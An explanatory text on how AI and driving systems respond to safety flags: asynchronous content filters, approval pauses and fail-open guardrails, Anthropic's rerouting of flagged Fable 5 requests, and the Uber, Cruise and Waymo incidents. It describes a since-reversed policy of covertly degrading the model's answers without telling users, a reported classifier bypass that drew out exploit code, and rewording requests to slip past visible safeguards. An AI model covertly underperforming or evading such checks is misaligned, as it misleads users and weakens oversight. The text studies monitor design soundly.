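Microsoft and Amazon offer two ways to filter streamed answers. By default, both hold each piece of text until a filter has scanned it. In the other mode, which both call asynchronous, text reaches the user before the filter has scanned it, so the filter is only a side-channel monitor for text already sent. Once the filter finds a violation, it blocks the rest of the answer, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

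According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter's signal arrives within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, of the offending text. That is about twice as much text as the software fault let through in Anthropic's 2025 test. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and by the time the filter marks the text as protected up to character 1,056, the user has already received all of it.

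Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode for internal tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It strongly recommends that applications act on flags that arrive late, for instance by removing text from the screen. Removal works for an insult but does little to protect a password that someone has already copied. Amazon doesn't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because masking has to happen before the text goes out. Microsoft warns that its commitment to protect customers against copyright claims may not cover material that the filter flags late.

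When Microsoft introduced the asynchronous filter in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023), customers had to apply for it and get Microsoft's approval. Now any customer can turn it on.

| Service | Default | Alternative | What can get out before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, input checks | Agent and check run together | Agent waits for the check | Tool actions, in the default mode |
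| NVIDIA, input checks | Checks run one after another | Checks run together, before the model | Nothing |
| Amazon Bedrock, answers | Service holds text until scanned | Service sends text at once | Text sent before the scan ends, in the alternative mode |
| Microsoft, answers | Service holds text until scanned | Service sends text at once | About 1,000 characters, in the alternative mode |

The defaults seem backwards. Microsoft and Amazon hold back text, which an application can at least remove from the screen, while OpenAI's SDK lets through actions that may be irreversible.

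### Pausing an action for approval

A developer who uses OpenAI's SDK can also mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the SDK returns a list of pending calls and the saved state of the run instead of executing the tool. The application approves or rejects each call, then continues the same run from where it stopped. Because the application can store the state, a reviewer doesn't have to be on duty when the request arrives. The delay is a risk, however, because circumstances can change before the call is approved. For example, an order that was safe to cancel on Monday may have shipped by the time someone approves the cancellation on Tuesday.

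The SDK guarantees the pause, but OpenAI lets either a person or a policy decide whether to approve the call. Its sample code for cancelling an order, which is only a demonstration, prints each pending call and approves it on the next line. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a person who sees many such requests may add little more protection than automatic approval does.

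OpenAI gives much stricter advice for authorised security work, where an agent attacks systems with their owner's permission. The application should compare each proposed action with the written terms of the job, including the target, the identity in use and the agreed dates. It should refuse any action outside those terms and pause ambiguous ones for review. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the application should block the action.

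OpenAI's separate Guardrails library does the opposite by default. If a check can't run, for example because the developer entered an invalid model name, the request continues as if it had passed the check. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, though the usual term is "fail open", and it calls the setting that raises an error "fail-secure". Failing open added few misses in the earlier calculation, which was for a monitor that was down 0.5% of the time. It could add many more here, because a check with an invalid model name never runs and the failure may go unnoticed.

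### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it routed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, instead of refusing them or letting Fable 5 answer. Users got a notice when this happened. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking and biology. To make the model safe for everyone else, Anthropic extended its earlier classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic reported that requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions and argued that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal.

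This is a reject policy for Fable, because its answer never reaches the user, but for the user it is closer to a continue policy. It mainly lowers the cost of a rejection, the *c* in Chow's rule, so the designer can flag more requests.

In the earlier example with a million inputs, suppose a legitimate user loses 0.2 by getting a weaker answer and 1 by getting none, and the weaker model does a tenth of the harm on the same hazardous request. The 9,990 false alarms then add 1,998 to the total loss, and the 900 correct flags add 90*H*. With the 100 hazards that the monitor misses, the total is 190*H* + 1,998. A reviewer who is right on 90% of flags gives almost the same total, 190*H* + 2,088, but needs 363 hours. Rerouting also gives a lower total loss than outright rejection unless *H* is above about 89.

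These figures depend heavily on how much harm the weaker model can do. Anthropic had a good argument for rerouting to Opus 4.8 because the public could already use that model, so an attacker gained nothing new. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers triggered. Rerouting would be a poor response to requests that are dangerous with any capable model, and Opus has its own safeguards for those.

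Legitimate users are affected much less evenly than the 5% figure suggests. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, harmless or not, so the notice might appear all day for a biologist but never for an accountant.

#### A wide safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the cybersecurity classifiers to flag requests it knew were probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, someone who finds a small way around the classifiers usually gets help only with something in the margin, such as routine defensive work.

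The margin was soon tested when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until July 1.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests suggest that the change prevented little harm, because every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but other laboratories can check it.

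### Safeguards that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had another set of safeguards against requests for help building frontier language models, such as help with designing AI chips or systems for training a model across many machines. Fable would answer these requests itself, but worse than it could, without telling the user.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since removed. That wording lists three methods: altering the user's prompt, adding steering vectors that shift the model's internal signals in a chosen direction, and training a small adjustment to the model. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

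Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting this work and for hiding the limits. It limited the work because it worried that Claude would speed up AI development in general and help developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. It also told WIRED that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips.

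The secrecy was meant to limit false alarms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic's developer account, which explains that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Someone who sees every flag can reword a request until the notice disappears. The classifier must then catch the rewordings too, and many of them will resemble harmless requests. Without a notice, people can't tell which rewordings get through, so the safeguard can be narrower.

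This is a real argument, and the critics mostly didn't answer it. They objected to what secrecy does to everyone else.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thought Anthropic was entitled to use visible classifiers even if they might frustrate users, as he wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But he could not trust a model that became less intelligent in his own field without notice, and he asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier there too. Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect pointed out in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that developers wouldn't know whether they were breaking the rules. He also worried that outside firms testing models for safety might unknowingly measure a weakened one.

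Others objected to Anthropic's power more than to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complaining that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by contrast, calls the restriction legitimate and the secrecy a serious mistake.

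Brown's point seems the most important for the design of a monitor. A user who sees a false alarm can reword the request, use another model or complain, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer can do none of these and may build on faulty code, believing it is the model's best work. Anthropic would also receive no complaints about false alarms, and so would lose one of the main ways to learn that its safeguard was broader than it thought. Because the company had announced the policy, AI researchers also had a reason to distrust any poor answer, including those the safeguards had not affected.

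Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Under the revised system card, dated June 11, flagged requests about frontier model development go to an Opus model with a notice, as other flagged requests do. The visible version has to flag more requests, as Anthropic had predicted, and WIRED reports that these may include more harmless ones. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it didn't fully repair the lost trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

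### What the rerouting did to benchmark scores

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble that even visible safeguards caused outside evaluators. Most tested Fable 5 through the API, where a flagged request produced a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure or have Opus 4.8 try the task. Some used Claude Code, which switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

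| Test | Score including Opus 4.8's answers | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 64.9 | – |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% (refusals count as failures) |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 93.18% | 55.56% (refusals count as failures) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | 22.8% (only tasks that Fable did alone) |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second when Opus's answers to blocked questions counted and 94th when they did not. The difference of 38 percentage points consists of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus then answered correctly. Because the lower score largely reflects what the classifiers blocked and the higher one partly reflects Opus's ability, neither shows how well Fable would have answered the blocked questions. On the broader Vals Index, the counting method made almost no difference.

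Results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus took over. The gap of about five points can't be attributed to rerouting alone, because the classifiers select tasks by subject, so the two groups contain different work and one may be harder. Opus also took over partway through a task and continued from what Fable had already done, so the 17.6% reflects the work of both models.

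The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offer a rough check on whether the rerouted tasks were harder. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable did alone and 24.0% of all tasks, which implies that it did slightly better on the rerouted ones. The rerouted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5, at least, so the change of model probably explains much of Fable's drop. The figures need some caution, because they don't quite fit together. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, and if Opus took over all of those, the combined pass rate should be about 21%, not 22%.

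Turning the classifiers off would give a cleaner measurement of the model, but the public can't use the model without them. Results obtained with the classifiers on describe the service people get, but only until Anthropic next adjusts it.

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests for a different reason. It didn't want to hand over its private questions to Anthropic, which keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Anthropic wants the data partly for what is in effect a slow side-channel monitor, which looks for attacks spread over many requests. Its inline classifier can easily miss these attacks because it judges each request as it arrives.

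### The rules up to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the switching rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Flagged requests about biology, chemistry and frontier model development now go to the newer Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. The substitutes can differ because each only has to be weak at the dangerous subject it handles. Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

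Anthropic does not reroute attempts to extract the model's reasoning to a substitute model, although at launch it sent suspected copying to Opus 4.8. Reasoning from Opus could presumably also help train a rival, so rerouting would protect less against copying than it does against hackers.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. They therefore cover input that a monitor would miss if it saw only what the user types, but a user can also trigger a block with text they have never seen. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back. Changing back may not help, because the flagged message stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

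Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable again or send it unchanged to a weaker model. This is a reject policy in which the user picks the fallback. Unlike a human-decided override, it doesn't let the user overrule the classifier. It suits people who would rather reword a question than get a weaker answer.

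#### Who pays for a block

If a classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request only if the flag concerns biology, copying or frontier model development. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these subjects had the lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026. Anyone who probes these classifiers now pays for each attempt, which recovers a little of what Anthropic lost when it made the safeguards for model development visible. Legitimate users also pay for false alarms in these subjects.

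If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the request and the text so far. The user also pays for Opus's answer at Opus's rates, although Anthropic gives a credit because Opus has to process the conversation again. Microsoft likewise charges for prompts that its filter rejects and for text the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

#### What developers have to handle themselves

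Programmers who use Anthropic's API get an automatic switch only if they set one up. A blocked request returns HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, along with a stop reason, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake a refusal for a finished answer.

The tools from OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA don't pass flagged requests to a weaker model by default either. Microsoft's filter returns an error, and NVIDIA's example returns its fixed apology. OpenAI's Guardrails library also raises an error, but a developer can suppress it and respond another way, such as by calling a weaker model. If the developer doesn't handle the error, the user may see the application fail.

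## Three road incidents in which the response to a warning mattered

A self-driving car that mishandles a flag can hurt someone, whereas a chat service that does so usually gives the user a worse answer or none. In the three incidents below, a car's software detected a person in the road, a collision or a dead traffic light, and much of the outcome then depended on the response its designers had chosen. Because these systems flagged hazards or uncertainty in traffic rather than out-of-distribution inputs, the incidents are more relevant to how to respond to a flag than to how to detect unfamiliar inputs.

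### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

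| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No reaction |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No reaction |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
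| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Delay ended; alert sounded and software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator took the steering wheel |

The speed fell before the impact mainly because the car was approaching a planned right turn.

The software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that the woman was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

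Uber's rules for emergencies then used up most of the remaining time. The company defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began.

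Uber said it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. A delay filters out hazards that disappear within a second, much as the rain monitor described earlier combined 20 images before raising an alarm. But at 43 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in that second.

If the hazard remained after the delay, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the crash. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The delay itself could make an avoidable crash unavoidable. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

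This was a continue policy for one second, with the operator as the fallback. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, but drivers in the studies described earlier needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take over.

Uber had reason to doubt this fallback. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. In autumn 2017, it had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

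#### What another response might have done

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react. An alert might have helped a distracted operator, but only if it came before the software recognised the emergency. An alert 3.8 seconds before impact, when the classification began to alternate, would have left an average driver about one second to brake. However, classifications probably change often in ordinary traffic, so such alerts could produce many false alarms.

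The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. The recorded speeds suggest that if the car had braked then, without the delay but within its existing limits, it would have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The reduction is small because the limits made the braking build up slowly. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph by the same rough estimate, and the woman would have had slightly longer to get clear.

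The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which Uber's software switched off whenever the software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car couldn't choose between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake prevented the crash in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research group tested the same model of car with a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber solved both problems and kept Volvo's brake on.

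One crash cannot show whether the delay made Uber's cars more dangerous overall. That depends on how many needless emergency stops the delay prevented and how many of those stops would have caused a crash. Such crashes were a plausible concern, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. These figures don't show how often sudden braking was the cause.

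Uber later removed the delay in stages and reported no increase in needless hard braking. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at higher speeds.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

Uber's car did too little after it detected a hazard. A driverless taxi run by Cruise stopped after a collision and then caused further danger by moving again.

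On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, stopped briefly, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an analysis of the incident from the engineering firm Exponent and released a redacted version (Cruise, 2024).

The taxi probably could not have avoided the first impact. It would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about when the woman landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

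According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the taxi's software could pull the car out of traffic after a collision or keep it where it was. Which fallback it used depended on factors such as who else was involved, which part of the car had been hit, and how severe the collision seemed.

The software detected the collision but got the location of the impact wrong. To locate it, the software used the positions of objects it had been tracking just before contact. The woman was lying on the ground, mostly hidden from the laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, so it had the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

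The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre was supposed to end. But an error in its map led the software to reject the location, so the taxi set off again after less than a tenth of a second.

| Seconds after first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | Taxi stops |
| 1.83 | Taxi starts to pull over, later reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to the woman's resistance |
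| 5.8 | Software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | Taxi comes to its final stop |

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not track them or identify them as a person's. It finally stopped the taxi because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a vehicle fault.

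#### How the fallback became the hazard

Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a stopped car can block traffic or be hit from behind, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. Cruise's software relied on object tracking to check for this, and the tracking had just lost the woman's position. The collision detector had worked, but it shared a weakness with the part of the system that chose the response. This is the kind of common-cause failure described earlier for monitors and models, but here it led to the wrong fallback instead of a missed alarm.

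The software used a reject policy, in the sense that it abandoned normal driving and switched to a planned manoeuvre. A more cautious rule would have kept the car still after any contact with a person, wherever the impact seemed to be. That would have left the woman under the car but prevented the dragging. It would also have blocked the lane, a minor problem by comparison. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that its updated software would have kept the taxi still.

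A human override could also have worked, but only if the taxi had waited for a decision. Cruise had remote staff who monitored collisions, and one of them said the car "was already pulling over to the side", according to notes from an internal interview. The taxi had moved off about 0.05 seconds after it stopped, too soon for anyone to intervene. If the car had stayed still, someone checking the side camera might have noticed the woman's legs.

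The incident can't show how much of her injury came from the dragging rather than the two impacts. It also can't show whether pulling over was a bad default, because that depends on how many other collisions pulling over made safer.

Cruise estimated that the same fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on simulations and driving records that the company reviewed after the incident.

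California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24, 2023, partly because the state's motor vehicle department said the company had not disclosed the second movement. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension and recalled the software on 950 vehicles.

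### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests for confirmation

Waiting for a person after a collision causes little disruption overall, because collisions are rare. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, used human confirmation for a much more ordinary problem, traffic lights without power, which suddenly became common on December 20, 2025.

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

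Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

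This was a human-decided override, and the car waited until someone answered. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. The earlier queue calculation assumed that requests were independent, but here a single fault triggered many at once, so a team large enough for the average day could be far too small for this one.

The waiting cars also made the emergency worse for everyone else. Stopping is often the safest fallback for one car, but many cars stopped at junctions can block traffic, including emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service resumed by Sunday evening.

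#### What Waymo changed

After the outage, Waymo announced a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. The update moves the cars closer to a continue policy, treating the junction as a four-way stop without human confirmation.

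Waymo's account doesn't explain how the extra information helps, but an example shows one way it could. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. About half of its reports of dark signals are then wrong, so a human check is worthwhile. If a third of signals are dark, the same software is wrong in only about one report in 500, so most checks add delay without correcting anything.

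But the information has to be current. Power may return to one street before the next, and a car that still has the signals listed as dark could misinterpret a working light that its cameras can't see clearly.

If Waymo had used a continue policy during the outage, its cars would probably have blocked fewer junctions. They might also have made more mistakes, since dark junctions can be confusing and other drivers may not take turns. As a compromise, Waymo could have set a time limit, after which a car that had received no answer within, say, 30 seconds would look for a safe place to park. This would have kept some of the protection of the human check and made cars less likely to wait in the middle of a junction, though it would have worked less well on streets that were already full.

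It's hard to judge how much harm the waiting cars did. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage and the number of disabled signals. That explanation is plausible, but the company has an interest in it. Its account omits the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number of staff on duty.

The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't establish that the cars can safely do without the checks, either. Even if none of these crossings led to a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about one in 2,300, by the rule used earlier for accident-free trials. The figure also combines crossings that staff confirmed with those that the cars made on their own.
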